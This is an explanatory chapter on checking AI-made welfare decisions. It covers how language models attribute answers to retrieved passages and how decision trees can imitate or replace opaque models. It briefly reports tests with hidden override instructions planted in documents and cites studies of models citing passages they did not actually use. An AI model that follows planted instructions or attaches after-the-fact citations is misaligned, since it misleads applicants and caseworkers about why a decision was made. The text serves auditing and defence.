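The language model that refuses the hardship grant can cite the council's guidance as well as write out its reasoning. A citation is easier to check than a chain of thought because it points to a text outside the model that a caseworker can read. Retrieval attribution means linking a model's statements to the retrieved passages that support or caused them. A cited passage may support a statement even if it played no part in producing it, or may have led the model to make a statement that the passage doesn't support.

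### How a passage reaches the answer

Most retrieval-augmented systems work in roughly this way:

1. A program splits the documents into short passages. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used passages of 100 words, partly because people can check them more easily than whole web pages.
2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program stores the embeddings in an index.
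3. When an application arrives, the software turns a search query into numbers in the same way and ranks the passages by how closely they match. Some systems rank by shared words instead.
4. The software numbers the best few passages, often five, and adds them to the language model's prompt.
5. The language model writes its answer and puts passage numbers after the sentences.

Some systems write the answer first and look for matching passages afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations from those systems can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations from a system that follows all five steps might, but they aren't guaranteed to.

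A citation after a sentence could mean that the search fetched the passage, that the passage supports the sentence, or that the passage caused the model to write the sentence. The search log shows whether the software fetched the passage, and a careful reader can judge whether it supports the sentence, but nobody can tell from the answer whether the passage caused it. If someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and the search returns a passage about Berlin, the answer and citation will look the same whether the model took the answer from the passage or had already learned it in training.

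### Citation recall and citation precision

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the usual standard for support. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies passages P with it and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s".

The statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can apply this test. "They are over the limit" needs expanding into something like "The applicant's savings on 3 March were above the limit for the hardship grant". The reader may also have to do some reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement gives 558 minutes for the trilogy. A reader checking a letter that adds 5,200 and 1,100 euros would likewise have to do the sum.

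The standard excludes source quality by design. A letter that accurately cites last year's guidance would pass, even if the council has since raised the savings limit.

Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically using a language-inference model, which predicts whether a statement follows from a passage. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their cited passages taken together. A statement with no citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation scores zero if its statement isn't fully supported, or if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages are enough without it.

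Suppose the search returns four passages. A sets the savings limit at 6,000 euros, B counts a child's account as the parent's savings, C explains how to apply online, and D sets the income limit. The refusal letter contains four statements:

| Statement in the letter | Passages cited | Full support? | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The savings limit is 6,000 euros | A | Yes | A |
| Parents don't qualify if their savings and their child's together exceed 6,000 euros | A, B, C | Yes | A, B |
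| You can apply again after three months | D | No | None |
| You can ask for a review within six weeks | None | No | None |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50 per cent. Three of the five citations score 1, so precision is 60 per cent. The letter cites C unnecessarily, but A and B both count because the second statement needs both. The statement about the review may be true, and may even be the most useful in the letter, but it lowers recall because the applicant has no source to check it against.

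An answer can get high citation scores without being useful. Software that copied out the top passage and cited it would score almost perfectly, so ALCE also measures whether answers are correct and read naturally. The precision rule is also limited because it gives no credit to a passage that supports only part of a statement when the other cited passages already support all of it.

The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, given five passages, reached 73.6 per cent citation recall and 72.5 per cent citation precision on factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. Gao and colleagues also had it answer without passages, then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Its answers were nearly as accurate, scoring 38.3 per cent on their measure of correctness compared with 40.4 per cent, but citation recall fell to 26.7 per cent. The citations added afterwards also did not show where the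 answers came from.

### Medical answers, legal research and research agents

SourceCheckup applies a similar test to medicine. It splits each answer into statements and checks each one against the sources that the model gave. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test seven language models, with 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50 and 90 per cent of the models' responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. A single unsupported statement is enough to fail a response, so a supplier could make its product look better by reporting only the rate for statements.

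A preprint from the same project, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that models without web access gave valid links only 40 to 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4 with a search engine did not invent links, but its sources did not fully support nearly half of its responses. The automatic checker agreed with the consensus of three doctors in 88 per cent of cases, which makes it accurate enough to detect a problem of this size but not to rank models whose scores differ by a few points.

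Suppliers of legal research tools have made bolder claims, such as LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran what they describe as the first preregistered test of such tools, fixing their methods before collecting results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that the test used versions from May 2024 and that the rates were 17 per cent for Lexis+ AI, 33 per cent for Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and 43 per cent for GPT-4. These figures include other errors as well as outright fabrications, so they aren't comparable with citation recall.

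The products have changed since then, so beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* urges caution in using the study in 2026. It also describes an April 2026 ruling in which an American appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that lawyers still need to open the cases they cite.

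Research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, have varied widely in how accurately they cite sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks. DRBench, from 2025, sets 100 doctoral-level research tasks and checks whether each cited page supports the claim. Citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. DRACO, from 2026, uses 100 tasks drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, and the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The lower figure doesn't mean that citations got worse in a year, because the tasks and scoring differ and real users' requests may be harder to answer.

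An answer can also be well supported by a source that is itself unreliable. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that Allaham and Diakopoulos audited four AI search engines in 2026 and found that about 16 per cent of the cited sources were AI-generated. The council avoids most of this problem if its software searches only official guidance, unless staff have added AI-written summaries to the collection.

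None of these rates measures how well the council's own letters cite its guidance. The council could check this with fairly little work by having two caseworkers score 50 old letters by hand, since each letter contains only a few statements and the guidance is short.

### Removing a passage to test its effect

To find out whether a passage caused a statement, researchers remove it and see what happens. The leave-one-out score for passage j is

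score(j) = P(answer | all passages) − P(answer | all passages except j)

The software computes the probability the model assigns to its original answer with and without the passage, which doesn't require generating a new answer. If the refusal has a probability of 0.90 with all the passages and 0.40 without the one that sets the savings limit, that passage scores 0.50. A passage about applying online would score close to zero.

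Removing one passage at a time gives misleading scores when two passages have the same content, which is common because councils repeat their rules in leaflets, web pages and manuals. Suppose two passages both state that a child's account counts as the parent's savings. The probability of refusal is 0.90 with both passages, 0.89 if either one is removed, and 0.30 if both are removed. Each passage scores 0.01, so both look irrelevant, although together they raise the probability by 0.60. An auditor who relied on these scores would conclude that the model had not used the rule that decided the case.

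Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences instead of one at a time:

1. The program splits the retrieved text into sentences.
2. It keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, removes the rest, and computes the probability of the original answer. It repeats this 32 times or more.
3. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a probability can't go above 1 but a sum of weights can.
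4. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. A penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which makes the model sparse.
5. The remaining weights are the sentences' scores.

ContextCite is a surrogate model, like LIME. It works well with few removals because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and the sentences it ranked highest mattered at least as much as those picked by leave-one-out and other methods.

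Random removal helps with the duplicates because it drops both passages about a quarter of the time. A linear model fitted to the four possible combinations, without the penalty, gives each passage the same clearly positive weight of about 1.5. But its predictions are still poor:

| Passages in the prompt | Actual probability of the refusal | Prediction of the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.95 |
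| Only one | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The linear model treats each passage as adding a fixed amount, but the second copy adds almost nothing once the first is there. With more copies, the method could miss the rule entirely. If five documents contain it, a random removal drops all five only once in 32 times on average, so a set of 32 removals may never do so. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this weakness and suggest holding out a few removals to test the linear model's predictions. It would be simpler for the council to group passages with the same content and remove each group as a whole.

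A sentence can also get its content from an earlier sentence in the answer. Suppose the letter reads "Your savings total 6,300 euros. This is above the limit." Removing the bank balances from the sources may barely affect the second sentence, because the total is already in the first. An auditor should therefore test the sentence that introduces the figure.

ContextCite is better at finding a passage that has improperly influenced an answer. In tests where hidden instructions were planted in a document, such as an order to ignore everything else, it ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95 per cent of the time, though some of the test sets were small. A council that accepts documents from applicants and landlords could use it to find out which document had steered the model.

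The method needs the probability of each token, which providers of the largest commercial models don't always disclose. A council without that access can delete a passage and compare the refusals over repeated runs, as in the postcode test. This is slower and less precise, but it measures whether the decision changes, which is what matters to the applicant.

### Answers from memory with a citation attached

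Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage had a causal effect on the statement. If a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful, which they call post-rationalisation.

Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer from retrieved documents, on real questions that people had typed into Google. After the model had answered and cited its sources, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document without any facts around it, and asked again. When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936) if the document was random, 57 per cent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent if the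 model had cited it for something else.

The 57 per cent figure comes from documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, though people often quote it as the share of all citations that are unfaithful. The model might also have taken its answer from the original source and then wrongly cited the altered one too. The test is good evidence that Command R+ sometimes matched words rather than meaning, and weaker evidence that it answered from memory.

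Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether a model answered from memory. They take a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it in the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the model repeats the original number, it can't have read it in the passages. On 800 factual questions per model, this happened for 1.2 per cent of usable claims with the smallest of six open models and 15.7 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate mostly rose with size, up to 13.3 per cent at 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

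In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for other claims. One model, reading passages that dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, answered that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory. A model that follows its sources can look worse. When one followed its altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967, its answer was faithful to them but obviously wrong.

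The rates depend heavily on how far the false number is from the true one. With Qwen2.5-7B, dates that were two to five years out produced a rate of 4.6 per cent, and dates more than a century out produced 16.3 per cent. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller change is the fairer test. The researchers' first attempt produced roughly double the rates because they had changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the right year in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics".

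Standard support checks couldn't distinguish claims the model made from memory from its other claims. Language-inference checkers averaged 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inevitable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is convincing for ordinary use, but in their test the cited passage contained a different number from the answer, which a good checker should have noticed. The result also shows that these checkers are bad at comparing numbers, which is worrying for letters about savings limits. The council could add a few lines of code to check that every figure in a letter appears in the passage it cites.

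Methods that remove passages did little better. On Qwen2.5-7B, leave-one-out scored 0.54 and ContextCite 0.51. Removing a passage takes away support for an answer without offering a different one, so a model that has memorized the right answer still gives it. The most successful method compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79, but at most 45 per cent of the claims it flagged came from memory. It mostly detects what a model has memorized, but Qwen2.5-7B still followed the altered passage in 191 of the 220 claims it could have made from memory.

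The council can use the same method without special access. A model may apply a rule it learned from another council in training while citing this council's guidance. To check for this, a caseworker could change the savings limit from 6,000 to 6,500 euros everywhere in a test copy of the guidance, including the headings, and run the application again. The applicant's 6,300 euros would now be within the limit. If the model still refuses her and gives the limit as 6,000, it isn't taking the figure from the guidance.

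### The exception that the search never fetched

Suppose paragraph 12 of the guidance counts a child's account as the parent's savings, and paragraph 31 has an exemption for locked savings that covers the applicant's trust deed. The software searches for "savings limit child's account" and passes the top five results to the model. Paragraph 12 ranks first, but paragraph 31, which uses the phrase "funds held in trust until majority", ranks eighth, so the model doesn't receive it.

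The letter refusing her cites paragraph 12. The search retrieved that paragraph, it supports the statement that a child's account counts, and removing it would probably change the answer. The refusal would still be wrong even if citation recall and precision were both 100 per cent.

A reader can't tell this from the letter. The test of attribution checks only what follows from the cited passages, and leave-one-out and ContextCite can't score a paragraph that was never in the prompt. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health information, distinguishes whether a source exists and supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the person's situation. Paragraph 12 is adequate for most parents, but not for this parent's situation.

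Searches often miss relevant passages. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the top five passages contained only 56.8 per cent of the answers to the factual questions. Giving the model more passages sometimes helps. GPT-4 gave more correct answers with 20 passages than with five, but ChatGPT showed no improvement. It would be safer for the council to split the guidance so that each rule stays with its exceptions, even if some passages become longer.

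An auditor who knows the guidance can test for this error by adding paragraph 31 to the prompt and running the model again. If the model now approves the grant, the missing paragraph caused the refusal. The applicant could also find the exception if the letter links to the full guidance, not just the paragraph that counts against her.

### What to store for each search

Any replay requires the retrieved text, but to repeat these checks an auditor also needs a record of the search. The benchmark results come from searches of a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, so the pages behind them never change.

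| What the council stores | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The text of each passage, with its heading and its number in the prompt | Whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it |
| The document's version and date | Whether that guidance was in force on the day of the decision |
| The search query, word for word | Whether the software searched for the right thing |
| The ranking, including results below the cut-off | Whether an exception narrowly missed the top five |
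| The index, the embedding model's version and the rule for splitting documents | Whether the same search returns the same passages |

The results below the cut-off are the most useful part of the log in this case, because they show paragraph 31 in eighth place. Many systems would leave them out because the language model never receives them. Twenty results with their scores take up very little space, and the council needs only one copy of the index for each version of the guidance, rather than one for each applicant.

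When an agent runs dozens of searches, even a complete list of its actions may not show an auditor which result led to which sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and record contradictions between sources. A refusal letter written this way would show paragraph 12 as a reason to count the child's account and paragraph 31 as a possible reason not to, so the caseworker would know to open the trust deed. The agent could include paragraph 31 only if one of its searches had found it.

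## Exporting a decision tree

If the council replaced its risk model with a decision tree of a dozen questions, it could print the whole tree on one page, and the applicant could follow her own answers down to the result. The page would contain the full computation behind the decision, unlike a citation or a chain of thought, which only accompanies the computation.

Exporting a decision tree means writing out a model, or an imitation of it, as a branching set of if-then tests. If the tree itself makes the decisions, the export is complete, and anyone who follows it correctly gets the system's result. If another model makes the decisions, the tree is a surrogate, and someone has to check how well it imitates that model. The two kinds of export can look identical, so an auditor should first ask which model made the decisions.

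The purpose also determines what counts as a good tree. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes extracting rules to replace a black box, where accuracy matters most. But a tree that explains a model still in use should repeat that model's mistakes, because those are often the outputs people most want explained.

### Growing a tree with Gini impurity

CART, an algorithm from 1984 that people still use widely, grows a tree by splitting past cases into groups with outcomes that are as uniform as possible. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini impurity:

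Gini = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group's cases that had outcome k. The impurity is 0 if every case had the same outcome and 0.5 if the cases were split evenly between two outcomes.

Suppose the council has 100 old applications, 40 of which it sent for a full check. Their impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. The algorithm tries every feature and every threshold, and for each split it averages the impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size. Two of the candidates are:

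| Question | Yes | No | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are savings above 4,000 euros? | 50 cases, 35 checked (0.42) | 50 cases, 5 checked (0.18) | 0.30 |
| Did the current job start less than a year ago? | 50 cases, 34 checked (0.44) | 50 cases, 6 checked (0.21) | 0.32 |

The question about savings has the lower impurity, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree. It then repeats the search within each group. Suppose the question about jobs splits the 50 applicants with higher savings into 30 cases with 29 checks and 20 cases with six checks. If the tree stops growing there, the algorithm assigns each final group, or leaf, its most common outcome, and the tree reproduces 88 of the 100 past decisions.

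Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) explain in *ACT* that the search is greedy. It takes the best split available at each step, even if a worse first split would have led to a better tree. The tree also copies any mistakes in the council's past checks.

### From a path to a rule, and from a rule to a file

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, with "and" between its tests. The small tree above contains three:

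- If savings are 4,000 euros or less, no full check.
- If savings are above 4,000 euros and the job started less than a year ago, full check.
- If savings are above 4,000 euros and the job started at least a year ago, no full check.

The hardship applicant has 5,200 euros of her own. If she started her job six months ago, the second rule applies to her.

To store the tree, a program needs the feature and threshold at each question, where each answer leads, and the outcome at each leaf. Common formats differ in what they add or leave out:

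| Format | What it stores | What can mislead a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Text from scikit-learn, a popular Python library | The tests and outcomes, indented by level | By default it rounds thresholds to two decimal places and cuts off very deep branches |
| PMML, a format for exchanging models between programs | Field names and types, tests, outcomes, and optionally the number of training cases at each point | The treatment of missing values depends on a setting that is easy to overlook |
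| ONNX, a format for running models | Numbered features, thresholds and branches | Without a separate list of names, "feature 7" means nothing |

Any of these files could contain the test "savings > 4,000" without showing whether savings include a child's account, because another program may have added up the accounts before the tree ran. That earlier step matters most to the applicant, so a complete export has to include the code or rules that prepare the inputs.

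### Trepan: questioning a network to build a tree

The council's real risk model is an ensemble of trees that nobody can read as a whole, so a readable tree would have to be a surrogate. The basic method is to run the model on many cases, record its outputs, and grow a tree that predicts them. But this method soon runs short of data. In the example above, two questions reduced 100 cases to a group of 20, too few to choose another question reliably.

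Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this problem by generating new cases. Their algorithm, Trepan, works in these steps:

1. It runs the neural network on the training cases to get the network's own outputs.
2. It finds the leaf where a further question could most improve the imitation. This is the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there.
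3. It generates artificial cases that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and runs the network on them. It considers at least 1,000 real and artificial cases before choosing each question.
4. It chooses a question, which can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. It stops when the leaves almost certainly contain only one outcome each, or when the tree has 15 questions.

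Trepan draws each feature's value separately, so some artificial cases may be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The tree could then use some of its few questions to imitate the network on such cases.

On four datasets, the trees agreed with the networks in 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test cases. They also predicted the true outcomes better than ordinary trees did. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5 per cent of the time, Trepan's tree 81.8 per cent, and a tree grown directly from the data 71 per cent. On a DNA task, Trepan used an average of 10 questions, compared with 155 for the ordinary algorithm.

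But those 10 questions contained 36 separate conditions, and a question with several conditions takes longer to understand. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility because comprehensibility is hard to measure. They didn't test whether people could use the trees.

### VIPER: imitating a series of decisions

Imitation is harder when one decision affects the next. If a tree learns to play a video game only from a network's games, a single wrong move can lead to a position the network never reached, so the tree has no example to follow.

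VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, lets the tree play and records what the network would have done in each position the tree reached. It adds these examples to the data, grows a new tree, and repeats the process. It also selects positions more often if a mistake there would be costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

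V(s) is the network's expected total reward from position s, and minₐ Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it makes the worst available move first.

In the game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that got a perfect score. A method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. VIPER's trees aren't the best possible compromise between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree can imitate the network well, the extracted tree will perform badly.

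Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a program can prove things about them. For a simpler version of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The proof program then found that from one starting position near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses.

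That is an excellent result for anyone who plans to use the tree instead of the network. But anyone who used the first tree to explain the network would have attributed to the network a fault it didn't have, and the later proof doesn't show whether the network ever loses.

### What 95 per cent fidelity leaves out

A surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity over 10,000 applications disagrees with the model on 500 of them, and those 500 may be concentrated among the people the model flags. Suppose the risk model flags 1,000 applicants for a full check, and the surrogate flags 500 of them and nobody else. Its fidelity is 95 per cent, but it can't explain half of the flags. A rule that never flags anyone would have 90 per cent fidelity. The council should therefore report fidelity separately for the people its model flags.

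It can at least find the 500 by running both programs and comparing the results. Cases where the surrogate gives the right output for the wrong reason are harder to find.

Suppose the small tree is a surrogate for the risk model. It correctly predicts that the applicant gets a full check, and the path gives her savings and her recent job as the reasons. The council can test this explanation by changing the job's starting date in the risk model's input and running the model again. If the score stays at 0.62, her recent job made no difference, and the explanation is false for her. The score might instead depend on an input like language skills, which could be correlated with short employment in the council's data.

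The tree also doesn't show why her score was 0.62 rather than 0.95, since both scores lead to a full check. The council could train a tree to predict the score instead, but it would give everyone in a leaf the same number, usually their average. If her leaf's average were 0.58, below the threshold, the tree would wrongly predict that she avoided the full check. Trees that imitate another model are least reliable for scores close to the threshold, like hers.

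Even if a surrogate tree always agrees with a model, the model may not work like a tree. *Pando* (2026) tests methods for explaining language models against known rules, written as decision trees with up to four questions on each path. It explicitly doesn't claim that a model trained on such a rule stores it as a tree.

### Size, instability and redundant tests

Trees are easy to read only when they are small. Trepan limits its trees to 15 questions, the number in a full tree with four levels, and *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly limits trees to 16 leaves. A full tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions. VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and the tree still performed slightly worse than the network.

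A large tree can still give one person a short explanation. If the tree with those 9,757 nodes were balanced, each path would have only about 12 questions. An applicant could check her own path, but an auditor who wanted to know how the system treats everyone would need a program to search the tree.

A small change in the data can also produce a very different tree. In the example with 100 applications, suppose the council finds that it did send two people with low savings and recent jobs for a full check, and corrects their records. The impurity rises from 0.30 to 0.33 for the savings question and falls from 0.32 to 0.31 for the job question. The job question now goes at the top, and the algorithm has to choose every later question again using different groups of applications.

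This is awkward if the council describes the first question as the most important reason for its decisions. A tree that makes the decisions still describes them accurately, even if the order of its questions is arbitrary. A surrogate's explanation is less reliable, because two surrogates with nearly the same fidelity could lead to different reasons for the same applicant's score. The council could grow 20 surrogates from slightly different samples and check whether the applicant's reasons stay the same.

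A path can also contain tests that didn't affect the result. Suppose a tree first tests whether someone's job is recent. If it is, savings above 4,000 euros lead to a full check. If it isn't, the threshold is 8,000 euros. A woman with a recent job and 9,000 euros in savings follows the path "recent job and savings above 4,000 euros". But her savings alone guarantee a full check because they exceed both thresholds, so proving her employment dates wouldn't change the result.

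Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed in 2020 that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the shortest sufficient reason. In most of the cases they tested, standard software produced trees with some redundant tests on their paths. They also gave an efficient method for removing these tests, and a council that sends people their path should apply it first.

### A fair-looking tree for an unfair model

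The surrogate's mistakes described so far are accidental, but *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) shows how a company could choose them deliberately to make an unfair model look fair.

Suppose the risk model flags 750 of 5,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 250 of 5,000 from another, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that flags 250 fewer people in the first group and 250 more in the second would flag 500 in each. It disagrees with the model 500 times in 10,000, so its fidelity is 95 per cent, but it shows no gap between the groups.

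A short set of rules won't necessarily exist that produces exactly this pattern. Aïvodji and colleagues' program, LaundryML, searches for sets that come close. It works with rule lists, which are trees in which every question has at least one answer that ends the process, and looks for the lowest value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates. A higher β favours lists with a smaller gap, and a higher λ favours shorter lists. The program returns many candidates, and a dishonest company can pick the most convenient one. In tests on American income and re-arrest data, the program found lists with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than the models they imitated.

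The program can also produce an explanation for one person. The list then only has to match the model's output for her and look fair for people similar to her, which is much easier than imitating the model for everyone. She cannot tell such a list from one that accurately describes how the model decided.

An auditor can avoid the trick by calculating each group's rate from the model's own outputs. If she has access only to the surrogate, she can't rule out unfairness in the model, even when the surrogate's fidelity is high. A well-meaning developer could cause the same problem by growing several surrogates and publishing the one that seems most reasonable.

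### Rudin's case for using the readable model

Rudin's solution to these problems is to let the readable model make the decisions. With a black box and a surrogate, people have two models to check and can't always tell which one caused a strange explanation. If the readable model makes the decisions itself, fixing an error in one of its rules also fixes the decisions that rule produces.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program with a questionnaire of more than 130 items, which American courts have used to estimate the risk of re-arrest. CORELS, a program she helped to develop, found a list of three rules that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. People may well object to this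 use of age and sex, but they can see exactly how the rules use them.

LaundryML is a modified version of CORELS, so the same kind of rule list can be an honest model if it makes the decisions, or a disguise if it merely describes another model that remains in use.

Rudin also argues that a readable model probably exists for many problems, because many different models often fit the same data with nearly equal accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for tables of meaningful facts, though a particular dataset may have no such model. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, which would give developers a reason to look for one. Rotterdam's model was so poor at finding fraud that a short tree would have needed little accuracy to match it.

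### Trees that a language model helps to write

A small council may have too few past cases to grow a good tree. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes up for missing cases with a language model's general knowledge. Given the features' names and types, the model writes simple rules, such as "age ≥ 20", and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 10. A program arranges the rules into a tree, trying those with the highest scores first and using Gini impurity on a few labelled cases to choose among them. The language model then reviews each path and can change the outcome at the leaf if its confidence is high enough.

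The finished tree runs without the language model, so it can be exported in full. The researchers report better accuracy than existing methods on several public datasets. Auditors should examine the last step, though, because the language model can overrule the labelled cases. It may also associate a feature such as "language skills" with fraud because of prejudices in its training data. The council should keep a list of the leaves that the language model changed and have someone justify each change.

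Distillation can also happen while a system is running. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) had a language model supervise a simulated warehouse robot. When the robot got stuck, the language model chose whether it should wait, find a new route or call a person. Its answers became rules in a tree, and the software relied on a rule once the language model had confirmed it in more than one run. After 200 practice layouts, the tree handled an average of 18.3 of 20 test layouts correctly without any help. The language model alone handled 16.3, and rules written by experts handled 18.

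The researchers then replayed the practice runs without the tree's interventions to see which were necessary. Only 41 per cent were, compared with 67 per cent for the experts' rules. One early rule, to wait whenever a pedestrian was in the way, looked successful because the robot usually got moving again, but the pedestrian would normally have left anyway. The software withdrew the rule after ten of its waits proved unnecessary or harmful. In a separate test on repeated layouts, the language model sometimes taught the same rule again.

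These results come from one simulated environment with staged problems, but the check would also suit a council. A rule that orders a full check for everyone with a recent job may seem to work well if most of those applications turn out to be fine, even though the full checks achieved nothing.

### The Agentic Classification Tree

Both of these trees need facts in named fields, as ordinary trees do. The usual reply to Rudin is that much of the world's information is in text and images. A trust deed has no column called "can the parent withdraw the money?" An ordinary tree can count words, but its questions then concern how often a word such as "nasal" appears, which gives readers little idea of what the text means. (Rudin's own response for images includes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but these are much harder to read than a short tree.)

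Grari and colleagues' Agentic Classification Tree (ACT) uses plain-language questions instead, which a language model answers with yes or no. To find each question, the method works as follows:

1. It starts with a neutral question about whether the text belongs to "the positive class", without saying what that class is.
2. The language model answers it for every training text, and a program calculates the Gini impurity of the two groups.
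3. The language model compares the texts that ended up in the right and wrong groups and describes what distinguishes them.
4. It uses this description to write a better question.
5. After several rounds, the program keeps the question with the lowest impurity and moves on to the next part of the tree.

In a tuberculosis example, the neutral question had an impurity of 0.495. Asking about severe symptoms such as coughing up blood, weight loss or high fever reduced it to 0.470, and asking only about coughing up blood reduced it to 0.468.

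The researchers compared ACT with DSPy, a program that improves a prompt by selecting worked examples, and with an ordinary decision tree that uses word frequencies. The figures for ACT and DSPy are averages over four small language models. The ACT column uses the better of two settings for each task, which slightly favors ACT.

| Task | ACT | DSPy | Tree on word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or allergy | 72.8% | 65.1% | 78.8% |
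| Spam email | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.7% |
| Attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules | 93.4% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| Bank customers likely to leave | 65.2% | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 95.1% | 95.2% | 66.8% |

The film reviews best support the reply to Rudin, because counting words misses irony and negation. But the simple word tree did better on the medical texts, so a developer should still try it before adding a language model. ACT's questions were short, and the deepest trees needed only about three per text.

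How the language model answers each question stays opaque. The record can show that it answered "no" to "Does any document stop the parent from using the child's money?", but not why. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may still include hallucinations and inconsistencies. Mistakes also add up along a path. If each answer were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all three answers on a path would be right only 86 per cent of the time.

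This is still much easier to check than a single answer to "Should she get the grant?" A caseworker can read the trust deed and answer the question about it herself, and the applicant can see which answer to dispute. This approach works best with narrow questions. If the question were "Does the applicant seem honest?", the applicant's surname or poor Dutch could influence the answer without anyone noticing.

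ACT selects questions because they separate past outcomes, so it could easily choose a bad one. Its tree for spam includes questions about writing quality, which are reasonable for email but unacceptable for a hardship grant. The council would need to check every question against its guidance before using the tree, and should also rerun each question on the same documents to see whether the answer changes.
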